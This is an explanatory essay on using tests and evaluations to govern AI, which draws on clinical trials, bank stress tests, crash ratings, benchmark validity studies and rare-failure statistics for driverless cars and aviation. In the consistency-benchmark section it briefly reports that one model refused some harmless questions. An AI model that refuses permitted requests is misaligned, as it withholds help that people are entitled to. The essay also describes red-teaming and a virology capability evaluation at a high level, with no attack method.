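# Testing and Evaluation as a Tool of AI Governance: Lessons from Other Safety-Critical Fields

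## What does it mean to govern AI by testing?

Governing AI by testing means using test results to decide, or help decide, whether a company may release an AI system, what safeguards the system must have, and who may use it and for what. Other industries have worked this way for decades. Drug makers run clinical trials before they may sell a drug, aircraft makers test a new design before it may carry passengers, and large banks show regulators how they would fare in a recession. Proposals for governing AI often use one of these industries as a model.

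The vocabulary is still unsettled, so some definitions are useful. An *evaluation* is a systematic assessment of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or what harm it could cause. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the word in a similarly broad sense. A *test* is one procedure within an evaluation. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems. In *red-teaming*, people or programs act as adversaries and search for faults. They often look for inputs that make a model misbehave, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. Developers tend to call all of this "evals", though they often mean only benchmarks. The *model* is the trained network, and the *system* is the model together with the instructions, tools, safeguards and people around it in use.

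### One evaluation from start to finish

In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos 5. It also published a system card, a document that describes how a developer tested a model and what it found. One evaluation in the card concerns viruses.

The question was whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a biological or chemical weapon and use it. Because no developer can answer that by letting somebody try, Anthropic looked at smaller questions it could measure, including how much the model knows about practical virology.

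For the tasks, Anthropic used the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from two outside groups, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. It consists of multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another model's results on the benchmark, the full set has 279 questions, 172 of which need an image, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

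The score is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Human experts had averaged 0.221, or about 22%, on these hard questions, and Anthropic decided in advance to treat any score at or above that average as notable. It then tested an early copy of the model that hadn't had the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal would have hidden what the model knew. The model scored 0.56, about two and a half times the expert average and almost the same as its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 0.57.

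Anthropic decided to treat the model as capable of giving this kind of help and to protect it accordingly. The protections included programs that screen incoming requests, limits on who could be exempted from screening, payments to outsiders who found ways around it, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic offered the same underlying model to the general public as Claude Fable 5, behind these screening programs. When the programs detect a restricted biology request in Anthropic's own apps, an older model answers instead. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are therefore two systems built on the same model, and the virology score describes only that model.

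Test scores were only part of the basis for this decision. Anthropic called its automated tests of this danger "one indicator among several". Red-teaming by experts, and an exercise in which biologists worked alongside the model, also pointed towards danger, and the company would have applied the protections unless it had compelling evidence against them. Anthropic also used judgement in interpreting the scores on a related test. It had set a threshold of 0.80 on two long virology tasks, and the model scored 0.91 on one and 0.77 on the other. The company did not take the lower score as reassurance, because it found that the model had written shorter answers and skipped small steps for which the scoring guide gave credit.

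OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model describes a similar sequence. The model reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability that OpenAI had defined beforehand, and the company released it with stronger protections. In both cases, crossing the threshold changed the terms of release but did not prevent it. The developer also set the threshold and made the decision each time, and a regulator could use the same scores differently.

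### Four uses of a test

What a test contributes to regulation depends on who must act on the result, and older fields have settled on different answers.

Drug regulators do not let a company sell a drug without satisfactory trials. This is *approval regulation*, in which a regulator requires tests and may forbid release based on the results. The trials check for harm, but they also establish whether a drug works and at what dose, as Amanda Craig Deckard, a senior director of public policy at Microsoft, pointed out in the last episode of Microsoft's 2025 podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*.

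Bank regulators use tests to learn how risk is changing in firms that are already operating. The law professor Kathryn Judge explains in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that in a stress test, the regulator describes a deep recession, the bank supplies its data, and the regulator's own model calculates how much capital (the owners' money in the bank, which absorbs losses) the bank would have left. A regulator that finds too little capital usually makes the bank build up more by holding back payments to shareholders. But test results don't always change how much capital banks must hold. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026), the American central bank, announced that the 32 large banks it tested would stay above their minimum capital through more than $708 billion of hypothetical losses. The results did not change the capital requirements that depend on the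 test, because the Federal Reserve had voted in February to leave those requirements unchanged until 2027 while it took comments on its models.

Crash ratings put pressure on carmakers by informing buyers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gives new cars in the United States one to five stars for protection beyond what federal law requires, but a car with a poor rating can still be sold. The agency runs one frontal and two side crash tests and assesses how easily the car rolls over. It then weights the results and combines them into one overall score, according to an NHTSA statement on its highest rating. CustomsMobile's *Vehicle labeling of safety rating information* reproduces the federal rule that requires manufacturers to print the ratings on a new car's window label, where shoppers will see them.

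That pressure is strong enough for the industry to care about the details of the tests, and even a voluntary standard needs a test method that the companies being tested can read. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reports that the agency planned to add features such as automatic braking for pedestrians to the ratings, then delayed the change to the 2027 model year after a group representing nearly all the major carmakers complained that it had not published its pedestrian test procedures.

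In computer security, the usual purpose of testing is to find faults. In a penetration test, a company pays specialists to try to break into its systems so that it can repair the weaknesses before a criminal finds them. Many software companies also run bug bounties, which pay independent researchers for reporting flaws. Neither has a pass mark, and a search may find nothing only because the searchers were unlucky or had too little time. Red-teaming is the nearest equivalent in AI.

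The same test can serve more than one of these purposes, but each purpose places different demands on it. Anthropic used the virology benchmark as information about risk, so it hardly matters whether the threshold is 0.20 or 0.25 when the model scores 0.56. If a regulator used the same benchmark as a gate, the exact threshold would determine whether a company could sell its product, and companies would have good reason to contest it or to train their models to score just below it. A buyer might instead want a rating of the finished system, since few buyers use the model on its own.

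### Microsoft's study of eight fields

Microsoft has made the broadest recent attempt to collect such lessons for AI. In December 2024 its Office of Responsible AI brought together experts from civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. Microsoft published the results between June and August 2025, beginning with an overview, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, and ending with a white paper that made recommendations for policymakers (Microsoft, 2025).

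Microsoft builds and sells AI, so rules on AI testing would bind it. It chose the fields to study and drew the general lessons, but outside experts wrote and signed the papers on each field, including Judge on stress tests, the lawyer Paul Alp on aviation, and Daniel Benamouzig and Daniel Carpenter on drugs. Microsoft would benefit from flexible rules, so readers have reason to check any lessons that support such rules against the signed papers.

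The most general finding is that every way of testing trades one aim against others. More testing before release can make a product safer, but it costs money, takes time, and can keep useful products from reaching people or small firms from entering the market. The experts also agreed that early choices are hard to undo. Stewart Baker, who wrote the paper on cybersecurity, spoke of the "DNA" of the historical moment in which a regime began. This matters for AI because governments and companies are making their early choices now, while the science of evaluation is still immature.

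Microsoft then contrasts the strict pre-release testing of aviation, medical devices, nuclear power and drugs with the more adaptive regimes of cybersecurity and bank supervision. The strict regimes often grew out of well-documented failures and rest on decades of detailed technical standards. They give strong assurance but can be expensive and slow to adapt. Banks and computer networks interact constantly with a changing world, so testing them is more useful for understanding risk than for triggering enforcement. The contrast is useful but slightly oversimplified. As Judge explains, a bank that does badly in a stress test usually has to raise its capital, and most people would consider that enforcement.

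What a field emphasizes also affects what it neglects. In the podcast, Craig Deckard described how drug regulation concentrates effort on the trials before approval, so companies do not always carry out the studies they owe afterwards, and regulators lack the resources to follow up on all of them. With little testing required before sale, the software field instead developed a practice of reporting flaws and rewarding their discovery after sale.

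Genome editing and nanoscience may be closer to AI than aviation is, because each is a general technique with many applications. Nanoparticles in building materials and in medicines, for example, reach people by different routes and pose different risks. Experts in genome editing and nanoscience found it hard to set a risk threshold before they knew how the technique would be used. This is a reason to test AI systems in the settings where they are used. Models also need to be tested on their own, because a model that can help make a weapon brings that danger into every product built on it unless someone adds a safeguard.

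Microsoft drew on the eight fields to identify three qualities that make a test suitable for governance. The virology benchmark is a convenient case to check against them.

*Rigour* means a scientifically sound definition of what the test is for, and a measure that fits the definition. The benchmark does well as a measure of practical virology knowledge, but much less well as a measure of whether a novice could make a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* draws the same distinction between knowledge and the ability to carry out misuse from end to end.

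*Standardisation* means agreed methods for running and reporting tests, so that results are reliable and comparable. The results that Anthropic and Beam's developers published on the Virology Capabilities Test show a gap here. Anthropic ran the version with images and compared its model with an expert average of 22.1%. Beam's developers left out every question that needed an image, more than half of the set, and used an expert figure of 21.1% for the remaining 107. Nobody should rank the two models by these results. Beam's developers did warn that their score did not represent the whole benchmark, but readers can easily miss that warning when the score appears in a table.

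*Interpretability of results* concerns how well a reader can tell what a result implies for a decision. (The study of a model's inner workings is also called interpretability, but is a separate subject.) An official who sees a score that sounds alarming, such as 0.56 against an expert average of 0.221, cannot tell from it how much more likely an attack has become or which safeguard would be enough. Anthropic could consider the score alongside its other evidence, which a reader who had only the score could not do.

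### The case against borrowing

A serious objection to borrowing safety practices from other fields is that nobody understands large AI models nearly as well as engineers understand aircraft. Checklists work in aviation because pilots and engineers know a great deal about how flights go wrong, and most items guard against a failure that somebody has already seen. A developer that copies the checklist without comparable knowledge is only adding paperwork. Staff fill in the forms, nothing bad happens, and they conclude that the forms make no difference. Under pressure they skip a step, again without consequence, and the shortcut becomes normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, called this drift the normalisation of deviance. The borrowed checklist can then be worse than useless, because managers and regulators still treat the completed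 forms as evidence of safety.

Two differences between AI and the older fields strengthen the objection. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that AI capabilities change so quickly that they are hard to audit before release, and that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than doctors do about the outcome of a trial or engineers do about airworthiness. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares AI with finance, drugs and aviation, and finds that these fields offer partial lessons but no complete template.

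But an analogy can be useful without providing a model to copy. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look for lessons about AI in the history of nuclear technology. She found that much of this work does not depend on a close likeness between the two, although critics often dismiss it because a bomb is a single kind of weapon and AI has uses throughout the economy. Some authors use concepts from nuclear strategy to describe rivalry more precisely, and others look for policies that failed. We can also learn from finding out why a policy that succeeded with nuclear technology would fail with AI. The control of uranium and plutonium, for instance, has led several authors to ask whether governments could control advanced computer chips in the same way, which only facts about chips can show.

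On this view, anyone who proposes borrowing a practice from another field is making a hypothesis about why it works, and should be able to name the mechanism. *Beyond Training* cites an argument that the European Union should reform its rules on reporting AI incidents to follow aviation's, by separating reports from legal liability and having an independent body investigate. The mechanism is that people admit more when the admission can't be used to punish them. That could be true of engineers at an AI company even if a language model has nothing in common with an aeroplane, and a regulator could find out by trying the reform.

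The objection is therefore strong against checklists and pass marks, which depend on somebody already knowing how the technology fails. It is much weaker against incident reporting and independent investigation, because aviation used these to learn how aircraft fail.

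## Does a test measure the thing we care about?

Doctors usually want to know whether a treatment helps people live longer or suffer less, but finding out can take years and thousands of patients. So they often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Researchers call this substitute measurement a *surrogate endpoint*. A good surrogate gets useful drugs to patients years earlier, but cardiologists learned in 1989 that a bad one can hide the fact that a drug is killing people.

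### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the early 1980s, cardiologists knew that people whose hearts produced many extra beats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very well. The US Food and Drug Administration approved flecainide in 1985, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. The approved uses of both drugs came to include irregular heartbeats that did not threaten life. The case for treating these rested on suppression, and nobody had shown that patients lived longer. A pilot study that began in 1982 had compared four drugs with a placebo, but its 500 patients were too few to reveal any effect on deaths, according to the summary in Veeva's *cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial cast*.

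The full trial, CAST, began in 1987. Investigators recruited people who had suffered a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable monitor. They enrolled 2,309 patients with an average age of 61, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). Each patient first tried the drugs, and investigators randomly assigned only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed to receive a drug or a placebo. The surrogate had therefore already improved in every patient they compared.

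The encainide and flecainide part of the trial had 1,498 patients, of whom 755 received a drug and 743 a placebo. The investigators stopped this part early. After an average of ten months, 63 of the patients on a drug had died (8.3%), against 26 of those on a placebo (3.5%), or roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heartbeats, but 43 patients on a drug died this way, compared with 16 on a placebo.

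The manufacturers then had to remove non-life-threatening conditions from the drugs' approved uses, the trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported in *Bristol-Myers' Enkaid, Riker's Tambocor Will Be Indicated Only for Life-Threatening Arrhythmias*. The investigators continued testing a third drug, moricizine, but eventually stopped that trial too because more patients were dying on the drug.

Only a comparison with similar untreated patients revealed the harm. Doctors would probably have missed it in ordinary practice, because they have little reason to suspect the drug when a heart patient dies suddenly, and fainting, further heart attacks and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in the two groups.

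People with extra beats die more often, but we can't infer from this what happens when a drug removes the beats, even though the original reasoning had sounded sensible. The beats may be a sign of damaged heart muscle rather than the cause of death, or the drug may have some other, harmful effect. The investigators could not say how encainide and flecainide killed people, but they didn't need to know that to stop giving the drugs.

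### A benchmark score as a surrogate

A benchmark score is a surrogate too. A hospital that buys a medical chatbot wants patients to get better care, and the chatbot's score on a medical exam is useful only to the extent that it predicts that. The hospital has to assume both that the exam measures medical knowledge and that a chatbot with more medical knowledge will give patients better care. In CAST, the investigators could count heartbeats accurately, so only the link between heartbeats and deaths was in doubt. With AI, the accuracy of the measurement is often in doubt as well.

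*Construct validity* is how well a test measures the property it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed to judge tests of traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models by separating a benchmark into the property of interest, the task that represents it, and the scoring rule. GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, is meant to measure multi-step reasoning. Its task is a set of school word problems, and its scoring rule gives credit for an exactly correct final answer. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics. Anyone who cites it as evidence of general logical reasoning needs a further argument.

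For their review, Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 benchmarks, selected from 46,114 papers at leading conferences by keyword, a language model's screening and human judgement. Most of the papers (78%) defined the property they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, and just over half offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

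Some of these faults are easy to overlook. More than a quarter of the benchmarks drew at least some questions from whatever source was convenient. Bean and colleagues explain the risk with a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it copes with larger numbers. The review is limited because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, and because it covered conference papers and so left out the private tests that AI companies often use for release decisions.

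Another way to check validity is to see which tests agree with each other. If two benchmarks both measure bias, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other, and the agreement should be weaker with a benchmark that measures something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that shared a label such as "refusal" or "bias" often ranked the models quite differently. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed about as well across the two groups as within each group, which suggests that the two labels do not pick out separate abilities. The scoring format, for instance multiple choice or an essay marked by another language model, was a better predictor than the label of which benchmarks would agree.

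BBQ, one of their examples, is a set of questions about social stereotypes. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The expected answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Across models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model, so a buyer who relies on it may be learning more about the model's reasoning than about its bias.

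Two benchmarks that agree only weakly can still both be good. Desai and colleagues point out that a safety concept can have several parts that vary independently, and each benchmark may measure a different part well. Treating either as a measure of the whole concept would then be a mistake.

*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2025) argues that AI needs an "evaluation science" like those developed for transport, aerospace and drugs. Its measures would relate to real-world performance, researchers would keep revising them as they learn from use, and institutions and shared norms would support the work. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury et al., 2025) likewise argues that benchmarks capture a system's immediate outputs but miss what people do with them. For a diagnostic tool, *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang et al.,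 2025) suggests looking beyond accuracy to results such as how many patients have to return to hospital.

### Good answers and good decisions

Andrew Bean, who led the benchmark review, also led the Oxford study *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), which measured how much people's decisions can differ from a model's answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

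Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did no worse on either measure. Participants often left out details that mattered, and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones that laypeople could not tell apart. Neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor their conversations with simulated patients had predicted these results.

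Poor communication is probably not the whole explanation. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, removed the conversation. They asked 600 people in Germany how urgently somebody with certain symptoms needed care, showed them a finished answer from either ChatGPT or Ada, a purpose-built symptom checker, and asked again. ChatGPT's answers did not improve people's decisions, of which 54.8% were right beforehand and 54.2% afterwards. Ada's advice raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%, but people who saw it were still less accurate than Ada itself, which had got 19 of the 27 cases right (70%).

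The evidence on whether trained doctors do better is mixed. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues had 50 doctors work through difficult cases, half of them with GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily have been due to chance.

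Later studies show that doctors do benefit from using AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 70.8% of questions correctly unaided and 82.6% with a model's help. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI also improved doctors' diagnoses, though doctors with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. Nobody could have worked out the size of these benefits from the models' own scores.

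The study of false reliance also shows how an apparent improvement in a model can do harm. When the model attached a supporting citation, doctors who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%. But they rejected incorrect advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. A benchmark that awarded points for citations would measure only the improvement.

Researchers in Sweden have tested AI much closer to the outcome that matters. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software estimated the risk of cancer, sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared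 with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. In interim results, AI also cut their reading work by 44%.

Detection is still a surrogate, however, because screening finds some slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the patient. A programme can therefore detect more cancers without helping anybody. The investigators followed the women for two years and counted *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. Interval cancers include tumours that the radiologists missed, and tend to be more dangerous. They were 12% less common in the AI group, at about 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but the difference could be due to chance. The investigators showed that AI was no worse on this measure, which was their aim, but not that it was better. The effect on deaths will take many more years to appear.

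### Best and consistent performance

Even when a test measures the right property, an average score can hide how often a system fails the same person or the same task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Google researchers built to expose this. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that differ only in details such as names or layout. Each model attempted every question six times.

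Suppose a model answers a question correctly on five of six attempts. Those same attempts can produce three different scores. The ordinary score is 83%. If we pick four of the attempts at random, at least one is certain to be right, so the best-of-four score is 100%. All four are right only if we leave out the failure, which happens in 5 of the 15 possible selections, so the score for getting all four right is 33%.

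Kelly and colleagues' strictest measure requires success on four attempts at all four questions in a family, or 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Single attempt | Four out of four on one question | Sixteen out of sixteen across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

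Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single attempt, but 29 points behind on the strictest measure. Some widening is inevitable, because small error rates add up over 16 attempts. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, it would get a whole family right only about 70% of the time. It actually does so 92.4% of the time, because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Such errors are relatively easy to find and warn people about. Across all the models, though, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right only some of the time, and a tester who asks each question only once can miss these errors.

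The percentages don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People who tried a sample of the final questions once each were right 90.8% of the time. The scores also depend on how reliability is defined. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer some harmless questions, and Kelly and colleagues counted each refusal as a failure. Without that rule, its score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4%.

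Whether a model's best performance or its consistency matters more depends on the decision. Somebody who wants to misuse a model can ask the same question twenty times, so a developer testing for dangerous abilities should give a lot of weight to the model's best answer, though a little less if the attacker can't recognise which answer is good. A pharmacist who uses a model to check prescriptions needs it to be right every time. A single-attempt average alone does not fully measure either the model's best performance or its consistency.

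### Are outcome trials too slow?

Trials that measure real outcomes would settle many of these doubts, but AI companies replace their models faster than anyone can finish a trial. The Swedish investigators began recruiting in 2021 and published their results on interval cancers in 2026. Kelly and colleagues were testing Claude Fable 5.2 only five months after Anthropic released Fable 5. The Oxford study has the same problem, since companies have long since replaced the models its participants used. A current model may well handle a confused patient better than GPT-4o did, but its higher exam scores are weak evidence of that, because the old models already did well on exams.

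Some trials are quick, partly because they measure outcomes that appear at once. Kopka and colleagues recruited their 600 participants in three days and measured the decisions they made about written cases. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients for a doctor's appointment. The researchers offered it to 5,960 adults through a health app and asked participants how well prepared they felt. Both outcomes are surrogates for health, though much closer to it than an exam score is.

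A better reply to the objection is that developers can keep using quick proxies if somebody checks them against occasional trials. Researchers would run trials on several systems and record both the proxy and the outcome for each. If the systems that score better on the proxy also do more good, and by a predictable amount, developers can use the proxy to judge the next few versions. Medical researchers came to trust blood pressure as a proxy in roughly this way, after many trials in which drugs that lowered it also prevented strokes. A proxy can also fail the check. The Oxford study used simulated patients as a substitute for real people, and the trial showed that developers should not rely on them.

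*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a medical benchmark built from real questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists rated the harm that could follow from taking or omitting each possible action. The AI systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a test that covered only dangerous advice would have missed most of them. The researchers then used the same 100 underlying cases in a randomised study of 101 doctors. Doctors with AI did better than doctors without it, but they often left out valuable recommendations that the AI had made, and they still scored below many of the AI systems alone. These results give users of the benchmark some idea of how much of a system's performance is lost when a doctor works with it. However, both parts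 of the study rely on experts' ratings of written plans, and neither tracked what happened to patients.

A proxy that has passed this kind of check can later become invalid. Blood pressure is a well-established surrogate, but a new drug could lower it and still damage the heart in some other way. Similarly, a new model could score higher for a different reason than its predecessors did, most obviously because it has memorised the test questions. A regulator that accepts a proxy should therefore decide beforehand which changes require a new trial. Because citations affected the doctors' judgement so strongly, a new way of presenting advice to users might need a new trial more than a modest rise in the score would.

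Researchers cannot run a trial that measures the gravest outcomes, such as the release of a virus. They can only compare one proxy with another, for example by checking whether models that score well on virology questions also help novices with harmless laboratory work. They must then use judgement to infer the risk of an actual attack from the laboratory results.

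## How much testing would show that an AI system is safe enough?

Even if a test measures exactly the right thing and an AI system passes every trial, the system may still fail in use, because a fault that appears once in 50,000 uses will probably not appear in 10,000 trials. The number of trials limits what a perfect record can show, and that limit is easy to calculate.

### What a clean record shows

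Call the system's true failure rate p. The chance that it passes one trial is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run would take remarkable luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't rule out is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

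Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 10,000 clean trials, then, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a million questions a day would fail 300 times a day. To bring this upper limit down to 3 failures a day, the developer would need a million clean trials. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials alone can't show that.

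A single failure in n trials raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. With no failures, moving from 95% to 99% confidence raises the limit only to 4.6/n. The number of trials needed depends mainly on the target failure rate, because showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials.

AI developers can run automated tests far more cheaply than a carmaker can drive test cars, so they may be able to afford a million trials. But every answer must also be checked, usually by another program. If that program misses half of the failures at random, the limit doubles to 6/n. If it misses every failure of a certain kind, no number of trials will reveal those failures.

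### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans were dying in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show that they were at least as safe as human drivers, driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

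Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to answer harder questions and to study injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as safe as human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's true failure rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
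| 20% safer than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the second row is so much larger because estimating the failure rate requires many failures. With x deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimated rate, so a margin of 20% takes 96 deaths. The mileage in the last row gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Smaller improvements are harder to detect, and a car only 5% safer than human drivers would need 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years with the same fleet.

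Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended adding simulations and pilot studies, and adopting rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the resulting dilemma. Cars released early may improve faster and save more lives overall, but their crashes could also turn the public against the technology and stop the industry.

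Ten years later, Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, has almost reached the first figure. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It accumulated them while running a taxi service, so most of the evidence came after release.

The total does not settle the question about deaths. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes, and it does not publish deaths as a separate category. Its cars also covered these miles on city streets, whereas the rate of 1.09 includes motorways and country roads. The comparison also depends on which deaths are counted. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so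 a fair comparison would have to include his.

Waymo now has plenty of data on less rare events. It compares the crashes it must report to federal regulators with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. On this comparison, Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of average human drivers. They had 82% fewer crashes that injured anybody.

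The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Driverless-car companies have had to report even trivial scrapes, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas.

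The size of the benefit depends heavily on which human crash rate is used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS used 1.27. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for unreported crashes and concentrates on the streets its cars use, whereas Teoh and colleagues took the recorded rate for the whole urban area. The two analyses also cover different years and count Waymo's crashes differently. Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in both, by 90% in Waymo's analysis and 76% in the IIHS one.

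Both analyses have other weaknesses. Judging which crashes people would report is subjective, and both rely on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. IIHS president David Harkey therefore called the cars safer "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

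Small numbers of crashes also leave some comparisons uncertain. The IIHS sample had only three crashes with cyclists, so Waymo's rate could have been anywhere from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo's larger and more recent sample shows 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

Being safer than the average driver may not be safe enough, since that average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) cites a judgement that people are a hundred times less willing to tolerate deaths caused by driverless cars than those caused by human drivers. Showing that driverless cars meet a standard a hundred times stricter would take 27.5 billion miles of driving without a death.

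### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation sets a much stricter target. A failure that could destroy an airliner must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which in practice means it is not expected during the combined lifetime of all aircraft of that type. Regulators reached this number by a rough calculation. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. If an airliner has around a hundred possible faults that could destroy it, each must occur less than once in a billion hours to keep the total rate of such accidents from rising.

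The rule of three implies that a maker would need 3 billion hours of testing without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once per billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying nonstop would take about 340 years to accumulate that many hours.

In 1993 two pairs of researchers explained why cleverer testing can't solve this problem for software. One pair, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considered statistical models that predict a program's future reliability from how quickly its faults disappear during testing. These models cannot justify a prediction so far beyond the period in which anyone has observed the program.

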